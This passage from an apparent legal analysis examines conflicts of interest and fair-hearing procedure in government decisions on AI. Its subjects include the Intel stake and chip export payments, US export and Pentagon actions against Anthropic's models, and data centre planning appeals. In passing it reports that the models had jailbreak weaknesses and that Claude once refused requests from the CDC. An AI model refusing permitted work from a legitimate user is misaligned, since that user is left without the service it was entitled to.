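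In *Gullapalli Nageswara Rao v Andhra Pradesh State Road Transport Corporation*, India's Supreme Court quashed the approval. It regarded the transport department as in substance a party to the dispute, so the department's head could not fairly hear the other side. It also objected that one person had heard the operators and another had decided, which in its view made the hearing an empty formality. English planning law allows one person to hear a case and another to decide it, subject to the safeguards that the House of Lords relied on in *Alconbury*.

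The chief minister then heard the objections himself and approved the scheme again. The operators returned to court, arguing that he was no more neutral than his civil servant. The court disagreed in *Gullapalli Nageswara Rao v State of Andhra Pradesh*, reasoning that the civil servant was part of the department, while the minister was only responsible for its business.

That distinction is weak, because a minister who must answer for a bus scheme may want it to succeed at least as much as the official who runs the department. Still, the two judgments suggest a sensible minimum for AI permits. If a technology ministry plans a programme of public computing centres, the officials who designed it should not conduct the hearing at which landowners and competitors object, even where the law lets the minister make the final decision.

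Private contact with an applicant is riskier for a minister than public enthusiasm for a project. In January 2020 the British housing secretary, Robert Jenrick, approved about 1,500 homes at the former Westferry printworks in east London, against the inspector's recommendation. He issued the decision one day before a new local charge on development took effect, saving the developer an estimated £30 million to £50 million. Two months earlier, the developer's owner, Richard Desmond, had sat near Jenrick at a Conservative Party fundraising dinner and shown him a video of the scheme. The two men then exchanged text messages. Desmond gave the party £12,000 about two weeks after the approval.

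The local council, Tower Hamlets, went to court and asked for the government's documents. In May 2020 Jenrick accepted that the timing of his decision created apparent bias, and the court quashed the permission by agreement. He denied that he had actually been biased. Another minister refused the scheme in 2021, after a second inquiry.

Westferry is a weak precedent because no judge ruled on it, but it does show what the government did not think it could defend. Jenrick's policy of building more homes was no more of a problem than Silkin's policy of building new towns. But Silkin made his promises in public, to the people who opposed him, and did not time his decision to save one company money. Meetings and timing matter in the same way for AI permits. A technology minister can say repeatedly that the country needs more computing power, but should not rush through one company's licence the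 day before a new fee applies to everyone.

### When the government applies to itself

A New Zealand energy minister once decided an oil licensing request in the government's favour. He had the power both to license oil exploration and to take part in it, and he belonged to a joint venture that found oil extending beyond its licensed area. His partners asked him to extend the licence. According to the Privy Council case report, he refused and awarded himself a licence for the neighbouring area, to hold on the government's behalf. That licence may have covered as much as 25 million barrels of oil, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Petrocorp Loses N.Z. Legal Tiff*. New Zealand's appeal court ruled that he had acted illegally, but the Privy Council in London restored his decision in 1991. If a legislature clearly gives one minister both powers, common-law judges may let the minister use both.

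The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive requires public authorities to assess building projects that are likely to have significant effects on the environment before permitting them. Article 9a, added in 2014, requires authorities to do this objectively and avoid conflicts of interest. Where the authority is also the developer, the state must at least arrange "an appropriate separation between conflicting functions". Britain copied the rule into its planning regulations in 2017, while still an EU member, and used the phrase "functional separation".

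The leading British case on the rule is *London Historic Parks and Gardens Trust v Secretary of State for Housing* (2020), which concerned the planned Holocaust memorial beside Parliament. The housing secretary applied for planning permission. One of his junior ministers took the application away from Westminster council, and another, Christopher Pincher, was to decide it. The ministry drew up a note naming who could and could not work on the case. A charity that protects London's open spaces argued in the High Court that these arrangements were inadequate, though it did not accuse anybody of bias.

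The judge, David Holgate, described independence as a ladder, an image he took from an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice. The bottom rung is freedom from instructions in the individual case. Higher rungs add a separate legal existence, protection against dismissal and a separate budget. The data protection authorities in the German case C-518/07 needed to be near the top, but Article 9a required only the lower rungs. Holgate compared the case before him with an earlier one from Northern Ireland, in which the EU court accepted that one part of a department could advise on another part's plans if it had real autonomy and its own staff and resources.

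He then set out what functional separation had to consist of inside the ministry:

- An identifiable person or team does the decision-making work, with enough resources to do it impartially.
- Nobody on that team, including its advisers, helps to promote the project or the application.
- The team does not discuss the project or the application with its promoters or with any other member of the government, except through the formal channels of the planning process.
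- The promoters do not give the team instructions or put pressure on it, or try to.

The judge required the ministry to fix four problems with its note. The note did not mention the legal duty, so staff might have treated it as mere guidance, and the ministry had refused to publish the full version. One passage let a senior official authorise discussion of the case with people outside the team, without requiring those people to respect the separation. The note also did not make clear that collective responsibility, under which ministers publicly support government policy, did not bind Pincher in this decision.

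The High Court did not accept the charity's most basic complaint, that Pincher's career depended on people who wanted the memorial. It held that the promoters could remain senior to the deciding team, that the housing secretary could approve the arrangements for separating the two groups, and that Pincher and his officials could keep working with the promoters on other business. The alternative was to give the decision to someone with no superior. The prime minister had no superior but also supported the memorial.

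That answer is a fair reading of Article 9a, which allows one authority to hold both roles, but it leaves a gap. A ban on pressure can stop a superior from hinting at what the decision should be, but an ambitious junior minister will know what the prime minister wants without a hint. The charity said it would have been content with a decision by a planning inspector, but the law did not allow an inspector to decide an application that a minister had called in. Pincher later granted permission, and a court quashed it in April 2022 on the unrelated ground that the inspector and the minister had failed to deal with a 1900 statute about the use of the gardens, as Landmark Chambers' *Planning Permission for Holocaust Memorial quashed* (2022) explains.

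Article 9a would cover a publicly owned computing centre if the project needed an environmental assessment and the authority that initiated it also decided whether to permit it. It does not cover chip exports or the release of models. A ministry that only encourages a private company to build a data centre is not the developer, so the specific duty to separate staff does not apply. Objectors would have to rely on the directive's broader ban on conflicts of interest. A government could still easily adapt the judge's four conditions for any licensing body that shares a ministry with a promoting body.

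### Judges who profit from convictions

The US Supreme Court's rules on judges' financial interests come from cases about small-town courts. During Prohibition, the mayor of North College Hill, Ohio, tried people accused of possessing alcohol and received part of the court costs, but only if he convicted them. He fined Ed Tumey $100 and made $12 from the case. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) the court held that this denied Tumey due process. The test was whether the arrangement would offer "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge", so Tumey did not have to show that the mayor had given in to it.

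In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the mayor of another Ohio village fined Clarence Ward $100 for two traffic offences. The mayor earned nothing from convictions, but he was responsible for the village's finances, and his court's fines and fees brought in more than a third of the village's revenue in each of five years. The US Supreme Court extended *Tumey* because a mayor in that position might convict to keep up the village's income. The state argued that Ward could have had a completely new trial in another court, but the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a neutral judge from the start. A flawed first decision is more readily accepted under European human rights law, as *Bryan* showed.

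The U.S. Supreme Court limited these cases in *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980). A federal agency fined a restaurant company for breaking child labour laws, and the law returned such fines to the agency to cover its enforcement costs. The court allowed this because the agency's official acted more like a prosecutor than a judge, nobody's salary depended on the fines, and the fines made up less than 1% of the agency's budget.

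A regulator may also profit by removing competitors. In Alabama, a board made up entirely of independent optometrists brought charges against optometrists who worked for a company, Lee Optical. If the board had succeeded, nearly half the state's optometrists would have had to stop practising as they did. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973) the Supreme Court upheld a finding that the board members' possible financial gain disqualified them from deciding the charges, whether or not the charges were well founded.

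An adviser's financial interest does not necessarily invalidate a minister's decision. In *Hot Holdings Pty Ltd v Creasy* (2002), the High Court of Australia upheld a minister's award of a mining licence despite an official's financial interest, essentially because the official had played only a peripheral part in the decision.

### The EU rule against licensing your rivals

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar position to *Gibson* through competition law, with less focus on individuals. In the 1980s Belgium's telephone monopoly, RTT, ran the network, sold telephones and decided whether other companies' telephones were safe to connect. RTT took a retail chain, GB-Inno-BM, to court for selling cheap telephones that RTT had not approved. In *RTT v GB-Inno-BM* (1991) the EU's court held that Belgium could not let a company that sold telephones set the standards for its competitors' products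 and check whether they met them. Fair competition required equality of opportunity, and RTT's power gave it an obvious advantage.

The ruling did not depend on whether RTT had misused that power. The court confirmed this in *MOTOE* (2008), a dispute about motorcycle racing. In Greece, nobody could hold a race without the consent of ELPA, a motoring club that organised races itself and sold sponsorship for them. A rival non-profit association never received a permit for its events. The court held that Greece could not give ELPA such a power without restrictions, obligations and review. It was enough that the system could lead ELPA to favour its own races.

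Putting the regulator and the business in different offices of one ministry did not fully solve the problem either. In France, a laboratory that approved telephone equipment belonged to the same ministry as the public network. The EU's court found that the laboratory was not independent, in a case the High Court discussed in the Holocaust memorial judgment. The directive in the French case explicitly required an independent body. EU telecoms law now goes further and requires a state that owns or controls an operator to keep regulation structurally separate from its ownership activities.

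In both lines of cases, courts consider whether the decision-maker could be tempted. Under *Tumey* and its successors, they look at what the deciding officials earn and which budgets they manage, while in the EU cases they look at the deciding body's position in the market. An official on a fixed salary may therefore satisfy the American rule while working for a body that the EU rule would bar from licensing its competitors.

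### Washington's share of chip sales to China

The US government has twice attached a payment to AI chip sales that need its permission. In August 2025 it said that the chip designers Nvidia and AMD would give it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, including Nvidia's H20. It then issued export licences. The arrangement had no published legal form, and Nvidia told investors later that month that US officials expected 15% or more but had issued no regulation requiring it.

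The 15% arrangement faces two legal objections unrelated to bias. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees in connection with licence applications. Calling the payment voluntary might answer the first objection, but it is hard to call a payment voluntary when a company offers it to the authority deciding its application. The arrangement probably raised little money, because China told its companies not to buy the H20 (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*).

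For more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, the government chose a formal tax. On 13 January 2026 BIS, the Commerce Department's export licensing bureau, began reviewing sales of these chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The next day President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on the chips under Section 232, which lets the president restrict imports for national security reasons, according to *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

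Factories in Taiwan make the chips, but the January policy requires independent testing in the United States before they go to China, so the import tariff applies when they enter the country. Critics still question whether this is legal, and they could argue that the tariff is in effect a tax on exports. Khawam reported that by March 2026 Beijing had conditionally approved purchases by large technology companies, but strict American licence terms had delayed shipments.

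The federal government could collect billions of dollars from chip sales to China. The January rule caps shipments to China at half of each chip's US sales, which would allow nearly 900,000 chips equivalent to the H200, according to Khawam. If China bought all of them at an assumed price of $30,000 each, the sales would total about $27 billion, and a 25% tariff would raise about $6.75 billion. That is about 0.13% of the roughly $5.2 trillion the federal government collects in a year.

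Under the reasoning in *Tumey* and *Ward*, the tariff probably does not disqualify BIS officials. The money goes to the Treasury, their pay does not depend on it, and 0.13% is far below the third or more of its revenue that Monroeville took from its mayor's court. But the result depends heavily on where the money goes. BIS has a budget of around $200 million a year. If Congress let it keep 1% of the tariff, it would receive $67.5 million, about a third of that budget. Officials would then have a strong reason to approve sales to protect their own agency, and the case would look much more like *Ward*.

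A financial interest disqualifies a decision-maker when the money reaches them or a budget they manage, the sum is large enough to tempt an ordinary person, and the payment depends on how they decide the particular case. A council that approves a data centre will collect local taxes from it for years, but nobody thinks this disqualifies every council from deciding planning applications. Those taxes are general revenue, collected at a rate the law fixes for everyone. The 25% tariff resembles general revenue, although the government collects it only if it grants the licence. The 15% arrangement resembles it less, because officials negotiated it with the companies whose applications they were considering.

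Even if an argument about bias is strong, there might be nobody who can make it in court. The payments give the government a reason to approve sales, and Nvidia would not complain about an approval. The people with the most reason to object fear that the chips will help China's armed forces, but US courts seldom let members of the public sue over such a general risk. An exporter denied a licence could argue that officials had favoured a company offering more money, but applicants for discretionary licences usually have no due process claim.

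The EU cases are much closer to the Commerce Department's investment in Intel than to the tariff, because a government that taxes chip sales is not itself selling chips.

### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take about 433 million shares in Intel, an American company that designs and manufactures processors. It paid $20.47 a share, or $8.9 billion, for 9.9% of the company. The government used money that Intel was already due to receive, made up of $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, and $3.2 billion under a programme to make secure chips for the armed forces.

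Commerce holds ordinary shares in Intel, but it has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a five-year right to buy more shares if Intel gives up majority control of its manufacturing business. In January 2026 Trump said the stake had already made tens of billions of dollars for the American people.

The Commerce Department, which owns the shares, also decides export licence applications from Intel and from competitors such as AMD, which sells processors for many of the same servers. Each extra dollar on Intel's share price adds about $433 million to the value of the government's holding, so Commerce could gain by approving Intel's exports quickly or delaying AMD's. It might not gain much from any single licence, because most are too small to move Intel's share price. The judge in *Ebner* was allowed to hear the case for a similar reason.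 Nvidia also agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in Intel, so harming Nvidia would not reliably help Intel.

An American court applying *Gibson* would probably not treat the stake as grounds for disqualifying Commerce's officials. The Alabama optometrists stood to win customers for their own practices, whereas BIS officials do not own the government's shares. A challenger could have a stronger case under *Ward*, in which the mayor's responsibility for public money was enough to disqualify him. The Commerce Secretary is responsible for both the investment and BIS, and the president praises the profits in public. But *Ward* concerned criminal fines rather than licence refusals, and courts usually defer to the government on exports.

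The arrangement would be much harder to defend under the reasoning in *RTT*, because AMD would not have to prove that anyone had acted unfairly. The objection would be that AMD needs permission from a part-owner of its rival. This is only an analogy, since EU law does not govern American export licences and a passive 9.9% stake gives Commerce far less power over Intel than RTT had over its own telephone business. But it suggests the right remedy, which is to change who holds the shares or who issues the licences.

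Congress could transfer the stake to the Treasury or to independent trustees, and ban whoever holds it from discussing licences with BIS. That would remove the Commerce Secretary's double role, though the president would still oversee both departments. Commerce could act sooner by adopting the four conditions from the Holocaust memorial case, with a named licensing team that has no contact with the officials who manage the shares. Even then, Commerce would still decide whether Intel, a company it partly owns, may sell its products abroad. The case for sending the decision elsewhere is strongest for Intel's own applications.

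## How can a company contest a US order against its AI models?

When the Commerce Department orders an American company to stop exporting an AI model, the company can appeal only to the head of the bureau that issues such orders, and Congress has barred most of the usual ways to challenge them in court. A company that the Pentagon excludes from its supply chain has more ways to object, even though it can still sell to everyone else. In 2026, Anthropic was subject to both an export order and a Pentagon exclusion.

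### The order of 12 June

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came in a confidential letter from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that licenses exports. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter because BIS uses it to inform one company that it now needs a licence for something that didn't previously require one. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published the text four days later.

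Commerce had often sent such letters to stop American firms from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented. The order applied to everyone except American citizens and lawful residents. The Next Web (2026) reported that it covered even Anthropic's foreign employees.

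Commerce cited two legal powers, and neither fits the order well. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. A Canadian engineer working at Anthropic has no obvious connection to those countries, and Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

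The second power, in section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. But it applies to technologies that several departments have identified together through a process that includes public comment. A challenger could ask whether that process ever identified Anthropic's models.

Commerce could send the letter without any other department's agreement, because section 744.22 lets BIS impose a new licence requirement on its own. The departments that review licence applications would have had a formal role only if Anthropic had applied for a licence.

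Anthropic had no warning and about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties, according to a customer's legal complaint described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It couldn't check nationalities that fast, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July after the company held talks with officials.

The government did not publish its reasons. Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways of "jailbreaking" the models, or getting around their safeguards against misuse. The company replied that these weaknesses were minor and that other AI models had them too.

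Both sides may have been partly right. A weakness that many models share may be more dangerous in a more capable one, which would be a reason to restrict Anthropic's models first. But a ban based on nationality is an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. Commerce's own testing centre could have tried it on rival models and shown Anthropic the results. Without such an exchange, outsiders could only guess at the motive, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic because of its earlier quarrel with the Pentagon.

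### Appealing to the head of the bureau

Part 756 of the export regulations lets anyone whom a BIS action directly harms appeal to the Under Secretary who runs the bureau. "Is informed" letters are not among the listed exceptions. The appeal works as follows:

- The company files a written statement within 45 days, explaining why BIS should reverse or change its action.
- The company may ask for an informal hearing, which the Under Secretary can refuse.
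- The Under Secretary may consult anybody and consider any relevant document, with no duty to show it to the company.
- The order stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it.
- The Under Secretary decides within "a reasonable time" and gives written reasons. That decision is final.

The Under Secretary can reconsider both the facts and the law, so this is a kind of merits appeal, but it is not independent. According to Just Security, media reports attributed the June order to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. If those reports were right, Anthropic would have been asking Lutnick's subordinate to overrule him. The procedure was also too slow to matter much, since the 45 days ran until 27 July, almost four weeks after Fable 5 had returned.

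Anthropic could instead have applied for the licence it now needed. Under its rules, Commerce has up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. If BIS intends to refuse, it must tell the applicant why, as far as national security allows, and give the applicant 20 days to respond. A company gets no such chance to respond before losing a freedom it already has. English courts since *McInnes*, the boxing licence case, have instead given more procedural protection to those losing an existing right than to those applying for a new one.

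### What a court may still decide

Section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's export control work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), including its rules on hearings, licences and judicial review. A company therefore cannot ask a court to overturn an export order simply because it was arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence, which are ordinary grounds for challenging an official decision in American law.

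Congress had understandable reasons for the exemption. Export decisions often depend on secret intelligence and diplomacy, and nobody can recall a chip once it has reached a foreign army. The second reason is weaker for a model that people use over the internet, because the company can cut off access, but stronger for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and keep.

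Two kinds of claim probably survive. One is that the order violates the Constitution, for example by punishing a company for its speech or denying it due process. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a man the CIA dismissed after he said he was gay, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court.

The other claim, that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it, is hard to win. The parcel company FedEx made this claim after Commerce asserted a right to penalise carriers for helping with illegal exports they did not know about. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed to consider the argument, but FedEx lost because it had to show that Commerce had obviously breached the statute, and a debatable reading by the agency was not enough.

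### Whether using a model is an export

The best argument that the June order exceeded Commerce's powers is that most of the people it covered were not receiving an export. The export regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user types a question and receives an answer, without seeing the model's weights, design or code.

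Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

Commerce will probably point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the regulations already deal with a similar risk in ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but Commerce does not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

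The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic employees who handle the weights directly, because access to the weights probably is a release. Commerce might also argue that some answers contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making a restricted item, a possibility the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised. But the letter named the two models, not particular answers or the items someone could make with them.

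The administration might have had trouble finding a better legal basis for the order. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the list of export-controlled items, but BIS rescinded it in May 2025. The president's emergency economic powers cover some services, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

The Harvard Law Review concluded that the order's legal basis was novel and uncertain. In an ordinary APA case, that might be enough for the company to win, because a judge would choose the best reading of the statute. But under the test that FedEx failed, uncertainty favours the government.

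### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington, asking a judge to set aside the June order. The American company had built its legal software on Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that the model was protected informational material.

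The government could reply that its order applied only to foreigners and that Anthropic chose to cut off Legion. That is technically true, but the 90-minute deadline made a shutdown for everyone predictable. A bigger difficulty is that Legion got its model back eight days after suing. Courts normally dismiss a case when nothing is left to remedy, although they make exceptions when the government could repeat its action or when such disputes always end too soon for a ruling. No decision appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

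The lawsuit shows that a customer might object to an order even if the AI developer prefers to negotiate. A customer has less to lose than the developer, which needs Commerce's goodwill for its next model. But Legion probably knew little about the jailbreak evidence, so it was poorly placed to dispute the facts.

### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two.

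On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply its models without restrictions. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to do so. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that he was directing the department to make the designation, and that no company doing business with the armed forces could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

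The formal paperwork followed on 3 March under two statutes. Section 3252 of the armed forces code concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Congress required FASCSA challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

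### The California ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She considered the president's ban, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252.

On due process, Lin first had to find that the government had deprived Anthropic of something the Constitution protects. She relied on the "stigma-plus" doctrine, under which official damage to someone's reputation counts as a deprivation if the person also loses a legal right. The government had labelled Anthropic an adversary and removed its right to compete for federal work. It argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or sue afterwards, but Lin held that the government had shown no urgency that would justify postponing notice and a hearing. The government also had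 little basis for claiming secrecy, because it later filed its whole record on the court's public docket.

Officials' hostile statements mattered most to the free speech claim. Trump had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance". Anthropic had to show that its public criticism substantially motivated the government's actions. The government could win by proving it would have acted the same way without the criticism.

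Insults alone might not have been enough. In another 2026 case, the appeals court above Lin's had excused hostile remarks in talking points that accompanied a presidential order, because the order had a legitimate security basis. Lin said that case was different because the hostility towards Anthropic was in the orders themselves. The Pentagon's memo on the risk also listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons.

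Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic for three months, wrote that four-page memo. The department's rules assigned the job to its under secretary for intelligence. Lin treated this as a breach and did not decide whether Michael was biased. Still, the case shows why functional separation matters even for technical advice, because a frustrated negotiator is badly placed to judge whether the other side is dangerous.

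Lin also found signs that the department had reached its conclusion before looking at the evidence. Michael dated the memo one business day after Hegseth's post, and the designation came a day later. The government cited a Supreme Court case in which an agency had lawfully favoured one outcome before reconsidering a policy, but that agency had spent six weeks on the reconsideration.

The department's explanation changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off its model during a military operation. A week later, he mentioned only the danger of future updates. He had also told Anthropic by email on 4 March, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext.

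Lin struck down the designation, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reports that she issued a permanent injunction. The government had already appealed her temporary injunction from March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September 2026, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion under FASCSA in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Act normally requires notice and a chance to respond before a decision, but an agency head can postpone both by declaring the matter urgent, as Hegseth had done. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the department satisfied due process because it promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair opportunity to contest it.

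Anthropic received the notice on 4 March and the full determination on 19 March, ten days after it had sued. It had received the department's answer to its request for reconsideration by 4 June, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The exclusion stayed in force throughout because the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend it in April. When it refused, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during a war.

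The majority accepted the department's view of the risk mainly because Anthropic controls how it trains Claude. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system using the model might "fail to engage". Under FASCSA's wording, it did not matter whether the company meant harm. The judges also accepted that the department could make a "clean break" instead of examining each use of Claude separately, according to the National Law Review.

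They gave little weight to the officials' insults. They held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, because the department had tolerated the company's AI safety campaigning for years and kept negotiating after Anthropic published further criticism. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the continued negotiations, reasoning that the department would not have tried to close a deal with a company it suspected of sabotage.

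Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed partly because they were applying different statutes. Lin was looking for evidence of an adversary, and a friendly email is strong evidence against that. The D.C. Circuit needed only to find a supplier that might restrict its product, and a department can worry about that while hoping to negotiate the restriction away. Lin was also reviewing the government-wide ban and the threat to contractors, which are much harder to explain by a disagreement over one contract.

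The courts also described the technology differently. Lin relied on Anthropic's lack of control over deployed models and on the department's testing of each new model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the D.C. Circuit considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates.

The two courts also disagreed about past incidents. Claude had once refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, while the D.C. Circuit counted such refusals as support for the exclusion. Both courts relied on documents. No independent fact-finder heard engineers from the two sides question each other's accounts. Such a hearing could have established what training can and cannot make a model refuse to do, leaving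 Hegseth to decide how much risk the armed forces should accept.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read "otherwise manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor that openly enforces a lawful restriction must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. The National Law Review similarly argues that any ordinary software supplier able to cut off a customer for not paying could qualify as a risk.

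On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon and its contractors must keep Claude out of their defence work, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

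### Refusing to buy and forbidding a sale

Like any customer, a government can stop buying a model, for example because it dislikes the price or terms or doesn't trust the supplier. The supplier has no general right to its business. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier. American courts also give the government more room to react to the speech of its contractors and employees than to that of other citizens.

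Lin held that the government had gone beyond a customer's role, because no ordinary customer can tell its suppliers to stop dealing with a company in their private business. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that part of his post. The FASCSA exclusion is closer to a purchasing decision, because it prevents contractors from using Claude in their work for the department but not elsewhere.

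Commerce's June order was a regulator's ban that prevented willing private buyers from using the models, including those with no ties to the government. Anthropic could survive the loss of the Pentagon's business, and the D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. A developer whose only product is the banned model might not survive a long shutdown.

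American statutes give companies stronger legal protection against the refusal to buy than against the ban, the reverse of what one would expect. FASCSA requires notice, a chance to respond and court review of whether the record supports the decision, while the Export Control Reform Act requires none of these for an "is informed" letter. Two of Anthropic's successful claims in California, that the designation was arbitrary and that agencies had imposed unauthorised sanctions, relied on parts of the APA that do not apply to Commerce's export controls.

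A company could still bring a due process claim against an export order. In August 2026, five weeks before the Anthropic decision, the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a company the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court required the government to give notice and a chance to reply before such a listing unless it showed a specific need for speed. Commerce would rely on the Anthropic decision and argue that an appeal to the Under Secretary after the order was enough. A court would then have to decide whether a jailbreak was urgent enough to justify a 90-minute deadline with no chance to reply.

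Even a successful lawsuit may take too long to help. Lin issued her first injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, but her final ruling took 171 days and the D.C. Circuit's expedited ruling took 200 days. By comparison, the shutdown of Fable 5 lasted 19 days.

### Which fair-hearing requirements each procedure met

The table applies the checklist for licence decisions to the three procedures. The checklist is stricter than the Constitution, under which courts sometimes accept a hearing held after the government has acted.

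| Requirement | Commerce's June order | Pentagon designation under section 3252 | Pentagon exclusion under FASCSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and legal basis | Partly met: the letter named the powers, but came without warning | Partly met: Hegseth threatened a designation, but did not say that he thought the models unsafe | Partly met: formal notice came after the decision, as the Act allows in urgent cases |
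| Disclosure of the evidence | No sign that Commerce disclosed any | Not met until Anthropic sued | Met late: reasons on 4 March, full determination on 19 March |
| Time to answer | Not met: about 90 minutes to comply | Not met beforehand; 30 days to appeal afterwards | Met only afterwards |
| Open mind | Untested in court | Not met: Lin found a "foreordained conclusion" | Disputed: the D.C. Circuit found no retaliation, but Hegseth had already called his decision final |
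| Reasons that answer the company's case | Not met: Commerce had not heard the company's case | Not met: Lin found the reasons to be a pretext | Not met at first, because the company had not yet replied; the department later answered its request for reconsideration |

The June order provided the weakest procedural protection, although Commerce might have defended the lack of a hearing if it had shown that someone was already exploiting the jailbreak. The FASCSA exclusion provided the strongest, largely because Congress wrote notice and a right to respond into the Act. But even under FASCSA, Anthropic had to send its objections to the department that had just excluded it.

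## What has happened when ministers decided disputed data centre applications?

Since December 2024, English planning ministers have approved data centres at four disputed sites just outside London: Court Lane and Woodlands Park at Iver, Buckinghamshire; Abbots Langley, Hertfordshire; and Manor Farm, Slough. All four are in the Green Belt, and none had its council's permission. Ministers overrode the councils but followed the planning inspector's recommendation to approve in every case. The government's wish for more data centres influenced these decisions mainly through planning policies it had already published.

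### How a disputed application reaches the minister

All four cases were recovered appeals, although campaigners and lawyers often loosely call them call-ins. A developer can appeal if the council refuses permission or takes too long to decide, and the minister can then take over the appeal from the inspector. In a 2009 case about a rail freight depot, the Department for Communities and Local Government, then the planning ministry, said it did this because the scheme mattered beyond its local area and was a large development in the Green Belt. Big data centres around London usually fit both descriptions.

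Three Rivers District Council told residents in *Government 'recovered' Abbots Langley data centre planning appeal* (2024) that the inspector then makes a recommendation instead of a decision. The minister sends the developer a decision letter, going through the main issues and giving each benefit and harm a weight, such as "limited", "moderate" or "significant". There is no formula for turning the weights into a result. The minister has to state in the letter any disagreement with the inspector, so anyone can compare their conclusions.

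### Court Lane and the change in Green Belt policy

A developer wanted to replace an industrial estate at Court Lane with a data centre of about 65,000 square metres, up to 30 metres high. Buckinghamshire Council refused outline permission, and the developer appealed. An inspector, Thomas Hatfield, held an inquiry in June 2024 and was due to decide the appeal. On 8 July, four days after the general election, the new Secretary of State, Angela Rayner, took over the decision, according to Francis Taylor Building's *Hyperscale Data Centre Approved in the Green Belt* (2024).

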